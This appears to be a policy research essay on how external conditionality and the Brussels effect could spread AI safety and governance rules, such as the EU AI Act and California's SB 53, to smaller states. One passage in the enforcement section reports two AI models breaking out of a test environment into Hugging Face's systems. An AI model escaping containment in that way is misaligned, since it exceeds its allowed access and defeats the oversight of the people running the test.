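# How external conditionality spreads AI governance standards to smaller states

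## What conditionality is and which AI rules it might carry

Conditionality means offering a state a benefit, or threatening it with a loss, that depends on the state changing its own rules. The government or body that sets the condition is the sender, the state that has to meet it is the recipient, and the benefit or threat is the lever. Lenders such as the World Bank have attached conditions to money for decades. The European Union has built its enlargement policy on them, since a country must adopt EU law before it can join. Governments well outside Europe have also rewritten their data protection laws, partly to keep data flowing from the EU. A sender could now use existing laws on artificial intelligence in the same way.

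*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017) describes conditionality as a bargain in which the EU names the rules it wants and offers a reward for adopting them. The other government weighs the reward against the burden of adopting the rules. If it refuses, the EU normally just withholds the reward. Under the paper's external incentives model, the bargain's success depends most on whether the recipient believes both the promise of the reward and the threat to withhold it. This account has little room for threats of punishment, which are common in trade policy. A government that raises a tariff and then offers to lower it again is arguably both punishing and rewarding. This still counts as conditionality, because the recipient's treatment depends on what it does with its laws.

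Rules also cross borders without any bargain. A government may copy a foreign law because it expects the law to solve a problem at home, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call lesson-drawing, or because it sees having such a law as part of being a modern state. Through persuasion, or "social learning" in their terms, officials come to accept the foreign rule as legitimate and want it for its own sake. A firm may also apply one region's standard everywhere, without any decision by the recipient state, because running two versions of a product costs more. GovAI's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* calls this the de facto Brussels effect and distinguishes it from the de jure effect, in which EU rules influence other states' laws.

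It is often hard to tell which of these happened. Suppose a country that hopes to join the EU passes an AI law that follows the EU's article by article. The similarity does not prove that conditionality was the cause. The ministry may have wanted the law anyway, its officials may have spent two years in EU workshops, and the country's software exporters may already comply with the EU's rules. Conditionality explains the law only if, without the reward, the country would not have passed it, or would have passed it later or in a different form. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier at first assumed that EU conditions always had a downside for a government, since it would already have adopted any rule it liked. They later allowed that some governments welcome a condition because it helps them beat opponents at home. Conditionality can therefore help explain a law even when the government wanted it.

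### The levers

EU accession is the largest lever. The EU and its member states require a candidate country to adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law, and in return offer membership, which brings funding, market access and a vote in EU decisions. A candidate that refuses stays outside, because every existing member must agree to admit it.

An adequacy decision is much narrower. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines how another country protects personal data and, if it finds the protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own, lets data flow there freely. Without a decision, firms must arrange their own legal safeguards for transfers, usually through standard contracts.

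In trade agreements, governments exchange tariff cuts or market access for promises about domestic rules, and the side with the larger market tends to write the text. If a recipient refused, the tariffs on its exports used to stay the same. With the agreements on reciprocal trade that the United States has signed since 2025, a recipient that refuses faces a higher tariff and can lose access it already had.

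In development finance, the sender is a lender or donor, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, a regional development bank or a single government. It can make a loan or grant depend on the recipient passing a law or creating an agency. If the recipient does not act, the sender withholds the money, and the recipient must do without it or borrow elsewhere, often on worse terms.

Access to AI chips is the newest source of leverage. American companies design most of the advanced chips that train and run large AI models, and the US government can use export licences to decide who may buy them and on what terms. A buyer in a country that rejects the terms gets fewer chips, gets them later, or gets none.

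These levers cannot all carry the same rules. An adequacy decision depends on how well a country protects personal data, so an AI safety law would do little to help a country obtain one. Accession to the EU requires a country to adopt the whole acquis, including the EU's AI law. The sender can in principle write any rule into a trade agreement, a loan or a chip licence.

### Data rules and rules on uses of AI

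Personal data rules have spread furthest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using information about a person. It gives that person the right to see, correct and delete the information, and it has an independent authority supervise compliance. It affects AI where a model learns from personal data or helps to make decisions about someone. It does almost nothing to prevent a model from helping somebody build a weapon.

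The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, mainly governs what people use AI for and sorts those uses into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to fill recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect only in December 2026. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The Act allows these, but providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The third level requires openness (a chatbot must tell users that it is a machine), and the lowest level has almost no requirements.

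The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to ensure that companies have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. A country that copied this part of the Act today with its original dates could impose duties that firms in the EU do not yet carry.

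In principle, a smaller state could enforce most of these rules, because the employers that sort job applications and the banks that score borrowers are inside its borders. It probably regulates both already.

### Frontier AI safety duties

A frontier AI safety duty falls on the company that develops a highly capable model, whatever its customers later do with it. The AI Act's version starts with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties.

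The first test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can amend the criteria as technology develops, and that a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

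Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for the provider. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. And it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

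Article 55 leaves much open, such as how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail in its safety and security chapter. A provider that signs writes a safety framework and applies it to four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and goes ahead only if the result is acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and, with some exceptions, brings in independent outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign and has no European standard to follow must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the article.

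California, home to several of the leading developers, passed its own law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

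Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce this risk, and they must comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It differs sharply from the EU's rules on some practical points.

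| | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute line | 10^25 operations; the provider can contest the presumption | 10^26 operations; from 2027 a state department advises yearly on changes |
| Size of company | No revenue test | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
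| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | California's Attorney General |

For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million. The laws also differ in what they require. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain SB 53 as a way of producing evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that California law sets no standard a model must meet before release. The Code goes further by making release depend on an acceptable result, although the company itself sets the criteria. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares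 with California's.

The choice of compute threshold matters a good deal because better algorithms now deliver capability that once needed more compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. A country that copied SB 53's 10^26 definition would therefore miss some of the models it was worried about, and a 10^25 threshold may eventually miss such models too.

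### Why it matters where a model is built

A smaller state is one with no frontier AI developer and a market too small to set terms alone. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a wider category, "AI middle powers", which also lack a frontier developer but influence how others deploy and regulate models. The group includes India, Japan and the EU itself. France and Canada are borderline because each has a company that trains general-purpose models, Mistral and Cohere respectively. Both companies' estimated compute is below California's threshold, which Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers.

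None of these places can regulate "at the point of model creation". Training largely settles what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but if it can, users can produce them wherever the model is available. The government where the developer works can demand documents from the company, question its staff and act while the model is still in training or internal use. A government elsewhere usually first sees the model as a finished product, from a company it "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

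The size of the EU's market helps it enforce its AI rules on foreign providers. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A country of five million people can write the same clauses into its law, but it has less leverage to enforce them because blocking a model would cost the developer very little revenue and leave the country without the model.

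The developer's home government can also decide whether a model is available abroad, and a country's safety law has no effect on a model the country cannot get. In June 2026 the White House forced Anthropic to disable new frontier models after an export ban (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). About two weeks later it let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use one of them, Mythos 5 (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*).

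### Adopting a law and enforcing it

A state adopts a rule when it puts the rule into binding law. It enforces the rule when an authority with staff, money and political backing checks what firms do and acts on what it finds. Paper compliance occurs when a state passes the required law but does not enforce it. Many AI rules have not even been adopted in this sense. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and similar documents.

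Conditionality tempts governments to pass rules without applying them. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that recipients respond best to clear conditions, and a requirement to pass a specific law is among the clearest. An official in Brussels or Washington can read a statute in an afternoon, but finding out whether anyone applies it takes years, and by then the sender may have given the reward. A government may also intend to apply a rule but lack the experts or money to do so.

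The gap between adopting AI rules and enforcing them can be wide even in the EU, which is rich and wrote the rules itself. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for supervising the AI Act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In July 2026, just before its powers began, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

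Enforcement has since started. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team for evaluating the world's most capable models, but few smaller states could assemble even that many people who know how to test them.

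## The view that large, believable rewards change laws

Whether a recipient enforces a rule probably depends in part on why it adopted the rule. The external incentives model, which political scientists built from the EU's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe, is the best-developed account of why governments adopt foreign rules. *Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) drew together case studies of many policy areas across the region and concluded that EU rewards best explained the spread of EU rules. The rewards worked better when governments found them credible and when the rules were less burdensome at home.

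### Four factors

Between sender and recipient, the side that needs the deal less has more bargaining power. With most candidate countries, that side is the EU. Whether the recipient government accepts then depends on the conditions, the reward, how credible the reward is, and what the government would lose by adopting the rules.

Clear conditions help because a government that can't tell what the sender wants will delay, do too little or take the wrong measures. Governments also look for the conditions the sender treats as essential and meet those first.

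Rewards work better when they are material, large and soon to arrive. EU membership brings money and votes in EU decisions, so it influences governments more than an association agreement or public praise does. Timing matters because a government takes on the burden of reform now and receives the reward later, perhaps after it has lost office.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that credibility depends on both a promise to reward and a threat to withhold the reward, and that strengthening one can weaken the other. A sender with little need of the recipient can easily turn it away, which makes the threat believable but also gives the recipient reason to doubt that the sender will ever deliver the reward. Late in accession talks the problem reverses, because the EU has put years of work into the candidate, which makes its promise look solid but its threat look weak.

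Adoption costs come in several kinds. A government may lose votes, coalition partners or power. It may lack the experts or money to apply the rule. The rule may also hurt a "veto player", an institution or group that can block the change, such as a coalition partner. Veto players can make a government turn down a deal that would have benefited it overall.

### The bargain as an inequality

Schimmelfennig (2012), in *Europeanization beyond Europe*, gives the basic rule: a rational government will not comply if adapting costs more than the reward is worth. With credibility included, the government adopts when

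credibility × reward > adoption cost

The reward is what the benefit is worth to the government today, discounted for the wait. Credibility can be written as the chance of getting the reward with the law minus the chance of getting it without the law. It is zero for a country that is sure to get the reward whatever it does, and also for one that is sure to be left out, so the reward gives neither country a reason to adopt the law.

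As an invented example, suppose a government values EU membership at 100 units. It sees an 80 percent chance of joining if it passes a law the EU wants, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Credibility is the difference between these chances, 0.7, so the expected gain from passing the law is 70 units. The government puts the burden of the law, in lost votes and new staff, at 40 units, so it passes the law, though small changes to these assumptions would reverse the decision.

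| Invented case | Credibility × reward | Cost of adopting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 40 | Adopts |
| A member state threatens a veto, and the chance of joining with the law falls to 40% | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 40 | Refuses |
| The EU looks ready to admit the country anyway, and the chance without the law rises to 50% | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 40 | Refuses |
| Accession slips by ten years, and the reward is worth only 50 today | 0.7 × 50 = 35 | 40 | Refuses |
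| A rival sender pays the government to leave the law unpassed | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 40 + 45 = 85 | Refuses |

In the last case, the rival offers 50 units if the government does not pass the law, and the government is 90 percent sure of getting them. Passing the law now means giving up an expected 45 units on top of the original cost. The government stood to gain only 30 on balance, so the rival could block the law without matching the EU's offer, as long as its own had an expected value above 30. To win the government back, the EU would have to raise its credibility above 0.85 or its reward above about 121.

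Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call this "cross-conditionality" and treat it as part of credibility, since a government with another generous partner has less to fear from exclusion. They thought the danger was limited in the Western Balkans, where the EU accounted for almost 75 percent of trade in 2016, against 5.5 percent for China and 4.7 percent for Russia. A rival can also threaten a loss instead of offering a payment, which affects the government's calculation in the same way. The effect also depends on how credible the threat is, and a court can reduce that credibility, as happened with the US tariff threat.

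### Evidence from the enlargements of 2004 and 2007

Twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. They adopted EU rules patchily until the EU offered them membership. After that, in Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's account, conditionality became the main reason they adopted the rules. Political risk mattered chiefly for political conditions such as democratic standards, where a government could lose power by complying. Ordinary policy rules rarely carried so large a risk, and how clearly the EU stated its conditions made more difference.

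Timing alone is weak evidence, because these countries were building market economies and would have needed many new regulations anyway. Statistical comparisons are slightly stronger evidence. *The internal value of external options* (2004) estimates that EU conditionality accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in regulatory quality among countries leaving communism. Part of that relationship could exist because the EU made its firmest offers to countries that were already reforming well.

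The size of the reward also seems to matter. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) followed 36 countries to the east and south of the EU from 1988 to 2004, and found that EU political conditions had strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return. For countries that cannot expect to join, Schimmelfennig's review of the literature found "low consistency and impact". Most states that might import AI rules cannot expect to join either.

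### Rewards, persuasion or copying

The main rival explanations are social learning (persuasion) and lesson-drawing (copying a law to solve a problem at home). Schimmelfennig notes that persuasion should work best when officials face a new and uncertain situation, want to belong to the group promoting the rule, meet its representatives often, and find that the rule fits their own traditions. Persuasion, copying and rewards can all lead to the same law, so researchers look for cases in which they would lead to different laws.

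Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, studied laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania in the 1990s. Three bodies pressed these governments on citizenship, language and schooling: the EU, the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which works to prevent conflict. Sometimes they only advised, praised and criticised. At other times the EU or the Council of Europe also made membership depend on a change. Kelley interviewed 76 people and compared the resulting laws with international standards, dividing the record into 64 cases that each covered one issue under one government.

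| What the organisations did | Law met the standard | Partly met it | Did not | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Persuasion plus a membership condition | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Persuasion on its own did hardly better than no involvement. It did worst where a law had strong opponents at home. In those cases, Kelley used a statistical model to estimate that persuasion alone had a 3 percent chance of producing a fully compatible law, compared with 57 percent when it was combined with a membership condition. When opposition was weak, persuasion alone had an estimated 74 percent chance, although that figure rests on five cases or fewer. This pattern fits the external incentives model, in which a government needs a reward before it will adopt a burdensome rule.

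Kelley also traced how individual decisions came about. On some issues the organisations argued for years without result until one of them added a membership condition. An Estonian member of parliament switched her vote on citizenship for stateless children because of the link to EU membership, and recalled that some colleagues openly gave foreign pressure as their reason for supporting the change. Latvia passed an education law in 1998 that ignored most of the OSCE's detailed advice, which counts against the explanation that laws simply improved as democracy matured, since the late 1990s should then have brought the best ones.

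Kelley's study can't show what a condition achieves by itself, because the organisations always combined conditions with persuasion. Often a condition put a law on the agenda and advisers supplied its content. Minority rights were also an unusually hard subject, and several governments had won votes by resisting them. A government may well want some AI rules for its own reasons, in which case lesson-drawing should explain more than it did in Kelley's cases.

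### When the promise weakened

Turkey and the Western Balkans offer another test because the EU promised them the same membership, but the promise became less believable. Turkey became an official candidate in 1999 and reformed quickly enough to start talks in 2005. By then, more than half of people polled in the EU opposed its entry, and France and Austria had announced referendums on it. Vetoes and the dispute over Cyprus later froze about half of the negotiating chapters. Turkey's reforms narrowed to areas that suited the government or where officials worked closely with European counterparts, and after 2010 Turkey reversed many of them.

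North Macedonia, then called Macedonia, became a candidate for EU membership in 2005 and rewrote many laws to match the EU's. The European Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but Greece blocked them over a dispute about the country's name. Law-making slowed from 2010, picked up in 2012 and 2013 when a settlement seemed near, and then slowed again. This rise and fall with the country's prospects of joining supports the view better than a steady decline would. Still, the country's leaders were also tightening their hold on power, which would have made reform less attractive to them in any case.

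Believable rewards could still persuade governments to make politically difficult changes. The EU made the start of membership talks with Croatia depend on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general wanted for war crimes, and Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal. Smaller rewards also worked if they were near and certain. The Western Balkan countries met demanding conditions in return for visa-free travel, which is encouraging for incentives well short of membership.

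After reviewing these cases, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier kept the model and made credibility central to it. In the published version of their review, they also acknowledged two weaknesses. The model's conditions are very abstract, so researchers have to specify them for each setting before testing them. The model also assumed favourable background conditions without stating them. A working state is probably one of these, because Bosnia and Kosovo, which were still struggling to build one, made the least progress.

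The first weakness is a problem for anyone applying the model to AI. If a country fails to adopt a rule, someone can always say afterwards that the reward must not have been credible. That explanation is convincing only if there is separate evidence of what the government believed, such as a veto, a poll or a broken deadline.

### After the sender has paid

The EU can't take membership back once a country has joined, so its largest incentive is gone and only punishment remains. If a member breaks ordinary EU law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. For serious breaches of democratic standards, Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the suspension of a member's rights, but only after all the other members agree that a breach has occurred. *A model of Europeanisation with and without convergence* points out that tolerance of non-compliance matters as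 much as the severity of the punishment, because even a huge penalty deters very little if nobody expects it to be imposed.

The external incentives model therefore predicts that compliance will get worse after accession, especially on democracy, and on democracy it did. Hungary's government from 2010 and Poland's from 2015 concentrated power and weakened checks on themselves, and the EU failed to reverse this. The EU had more success when a measure also broke an ordinary EU law. When Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, for example, the EU could act through its normal procedure. Hungary eventually complied, but the judges it had forced out received compensation instead of getting their posts back.

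The prediction failed for ordinary EU law. In *Larger and more law abiding?*, Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017) compared new members with old ones over the ten years after each enlargement. They counted "reasoned opinions", the formal notices in which the Commission tells a member it is breaking EU law. The countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 generally received fewer than the older members. Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, received more than twice as many as the older members by their sixth year. Both groups had relatively weak administrations, and the eastern entrants were poorer.

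Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute the difference to the conditions that the eastern countries had to meet before they joined. They considered and rejected other explanations, including a honeymoon period and generous temporary exemptions. But with so few enlargements to compare, it is hard to rule out other causes particular to the eastern one. A plausible mechanism is that the candidates built offices to manage EU law and kept them after accession. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier cite evidence that new members with better offices later complied better.

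Fewer formal violations might also mean that people noticed fewer breaches. The Commission depends heavily on complaints from citizens, firms and campaign groups to learn when a state is misapplying a law. In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, Falkner and Treib (2007) looked more closely at four new members: the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. Their team interviewed officials and held group discussions with people affected by EU rules on working time and equal treatment at work. All four countries had systematic problems applying and enforcing the rules, and Falkner and Treib placed them in a "world of dead letters". This group includes Slovakia, which has one of the best records in the EU by Börzel and Sedelmeier's count.

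The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Falkner and Treib examined three labour directives in 2005 and 2006, while the infringement figures cover all EU law over a decade. Falkner and Treib also found no sign that the new members had relaxed their efforts in "revenge" for years of pressure, and they put two older members, Ireland and Italy, in the same group as the new ones. Later studies that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier review did not find that new members generally apply directives worse than old ones. Conditionality before accession seems to have produced lasting laws and offices to manage them, but how far it changed what employers did is much less certain.

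This record is also relevant to the rival explanations. A government that adopted a rule only for the reward should drop it after receiving the reward, unless it has since come to believe in the rule. The good record on ordinary law may therefore be partly due to social learning, or simply to the difficulty of repealing laws that firms and officials are used to.

### Predictions for AI rules

If the model is right, the prospect of EU membership should spread AI rules further than any other incentive, because it is the largest reward and requires candidates to adopt the whole body of EU law. A country that expects to join within a few years should adopt the AI Act's rules sooner and more fully than one whose accession a member state is blocking. If today's candidates pass AI laws at much the same pace whatever their prospects, something other than the reward is driving them. The postponement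 of the Act's high-risk duties should slow adoption in all candidate countries, since governments tend to put off meeting conditions that are unclear.

An adequacy decision is a smaller reward, so it should change data protection law mainly where the change is easy to make and the government believes the Commission might refuse. In trade, a country that sells a lot to the United States should hesitate to adopt European rules that Washington opposes, even if nobody at home objects to them. A lender should get more enforcement if it pays in instalments, after checking what the new agency has done. If it pays in full on the day parliament passes a law, it has nothing left to offer in return for enforcement.

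Access to chips is a large reward that arrives quickly and that the US government can cut off fairly easily. It should be a strong incentive as long as buyers believe that American officials would refuse a sale over safety, and a weaker one once another supplier offers comparable chips without the condition.

A state without a frontier AI developer has no such company at home to fight a law imposing frontier safety duties, so a modest reward should be enough to get the law passed. Enforcing it would be much harder, because the state would need scarce experts and would have to be willing to lose access to a model its citizens and firms use. The external incentives model therefore predicts that smaller states would pass these laws readily but enforce them poorly, unless the reward depends on enforcement.

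## The view that markets spread rules without conditions

A smaller state's failure to enforce a rule matters less if companies follow the rule there anyway. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for one way this happens. When a company sells its EU-compliant product everywhere, customers in countries with weaker laws get the EU's standard too. The EU makes those countries no offers or threats, and their governments may not know that this is happening.

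### Bradford's five conditions

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out the conditions in Bradford's theory. The EU market has to be attractive enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU needs regulatory capacity, meaning the ability to design and impose rules. The rules have to be strict, so that a product that meets them will probably be legal elsewhere too. The target has to be inelastic, meaning tougher rules don't change demand for the product much. If customers gave up a product once compliance made it more expensive or less useful, the EU market would shrink and companies would have less reason to serve it. The product also has to be non-divisible, meaning that for economic or other reasons the company can't make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

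With AI, most of the argument is about divisibility. A company that already sells a compliant version in the EU will sell it everywhere if

cost of keeping a second version > extra profit from a laxer version outside the EU

The cost on the left includes separate engineering, testing and support. The profit on the right comes from cheaper compliance and from customers who prefer the laxer product. This profit can be negative, because some customers take EU compliance as a sign of quality. Here a company, rather than a government, compares the two, and the recipient government's preferences don't affect the decision.

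This is the de facto Brussels effect. Bradford's explanation of the de jure form starts with the same companies. An exporter that has paid to meet the EU's standard wants its domestic rivals to pay too, so it lobbies its own government for a similar law, again without the EU setting any condition.

In practice, researchers use "de jure" more loosely. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung's 2022 GovAI study of the Brussels effect describes four ways in which EU rules can enter foreign law. A government may copy a law it thinks is good. The EU may promote its model in international bodies. Copying may be cheaper because companies already comply. The EU may also reward copying, for instance through trade rules, which is conditionality. A count of countries with EU-style laws therefore can't show which of the two views is right. Writers often treat the spread of the EU's data protection law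 as the great success of the Brussels effect, although hopes of an adequacy decision drove part of it.

Some foreign companies also follow EU rules because the rules legally bind them. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes this direct reach from the other things people call a Brussels effect. The AI Act covers a provider anywhere in the world if people in the EU use its system's output. A firm in Nairobi whose AI system sorts job applications for an employer in Munich therefore has to follow the Act for that work. The Brussels effect begins only if the firm also follows the Act's rules when it sorts applications for employers in Nairobi.

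### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to the draft AI Act in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. The duties for high-risk systems would cover an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and they expected the rules to spread abroad through some of those systems.

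Much of their reasoning rests on what they call "early forking". If a rule forces a developer to change a basic feature at the start of a project, a non-compliant version has to branch off at that point, and the developer may have to maintain two sets of technology from then on. This makes selling one compliant version more attractive. They thought this would apply most to requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They expected a much weaker effect in markets that are already regional, such as credit scoring, where a lender may well use a different system in each country.

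| Part of the draft Act | Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices, some tools for managing workers, some legal software | De facto spread particularly likely | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Credit scoring, many government systems | De facto spread less likely | High-risk duties postponed as well |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Modest chance of spread | Duties to mark AI content began in August 2026 |
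| Foundation models, on which companies build other products | Some spread possible, though the draft set no duties for them | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Similar laws in other countries | Likely for parts of the Act, above all among close trading partners | Few close copies |

An analysis by the Brookings think tank that year predicted a more limited effect. It predicted that AI in regulated products would change worldwide, but that foreign governments and international standards bodies would heavily influence those changes. Systems for local use would hardly change unless they were part of an international platform. Its prediction about disclosure, however, was the stronger of the two, with most websites and apps everywhere telling users when they were talking to a chatbot.

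The central forecast concerns high-risk systems and remains untested because the duties on them don't apply yet. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, and those rules are now the best place to look for a de facto effect.

They also assumed that companies would stay in the EU, and recent evidence mostly supports them. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, and data protection law was the main obstacle. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, although their data end before the Commission could enforce the duties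 for general-purpose models. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model.

So these developers generally want the EU market enough to accept its rules. But a company can also respond to a strict rule by delaying or withholding a product where the rule applies. For 71 days in 2024, Americans could use the web app for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model, but Europeans could not. A delay like this does not protect anyone outside the EU.

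### Can a developer split its markets?

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether developers will apply the AI Act's requirements outside the EU. Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that AI compliance can be split by market in a way that data protection compliance could not. To satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation, companies rebuilt the systems that collected, stored and processed personal data, and keeping a weaker parallel system for other countries then made no economic sense. An AI developer can ship the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers whatever their own law requires. Producing two sets of paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

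Writing for the ILINA Program, a research group concerned with AI safety in the Global South, M. V. Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that a developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice will follow it everywhere. Iradukunda reasoned that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products built around it, and that customising a model for each market is expensive.

They disagree less than it first appears. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk might eventually require changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough. Both would therefore expect a rule that changes the model to spread further than one that changes a document. They disagree about how much of the Code consists of rules that change the model.

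### One model in two markets

A hypothetical developer sells the same model in the EU and in a small state outside it that has no AI law. The developer earns $2 billion a year in the EU and $8 billion everywhere else, including $10 million in the small state. To meet the risk limits in its safety framework, it trains the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous pathogens.

The developer could make a second version without this training. Suppose that tuning, testing and running it would cost $30 million a year, and that customers in the small state liked it enough to add $500,000 to the developer's profit before those costs, or 5 percent of current revenue there. The developer would then not build it for the small state alone.

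The developer could, however, sell the laxer version in every market outside the EU. An added profit of 1 percent of revenue across those markets would be worth $80 million, more than enough to cover the second version, which would break even at just under 0.4 percent. The small state would then get the laxer version, since a market of that size has almost no influence on the decision and gets whichever version the developer makes for larger ones.

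A developer would probably earn almost nothing extra by selling a version that helps with pathogens, since few paying customers want that help and one disaster could ruin the company. Developers are therefore likely to make a single safe version. The outcome is less clear for cybersecurity, because a model that refuses to write attack code also frustrates people who test their own defences. Developers already offer different versions or levels of access for this work. GovAI's release data include GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. Those restrictions depend on the customer rather than on which country's rules apply, but they show that a developer can maintain more than one version when enough money or risk is at stake.

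Training the model to refuse is only one of the safety measures a developer might take. The others differ a good deal in how easily the developer could limit them to the EU.

| Safety measure | Can the developer limit it to the EU? | What the small state gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, but it needs a second version | The same protection, if there is only one version |
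| Protecting the model against theft | Not if both markets use the same copy | The full benefit |
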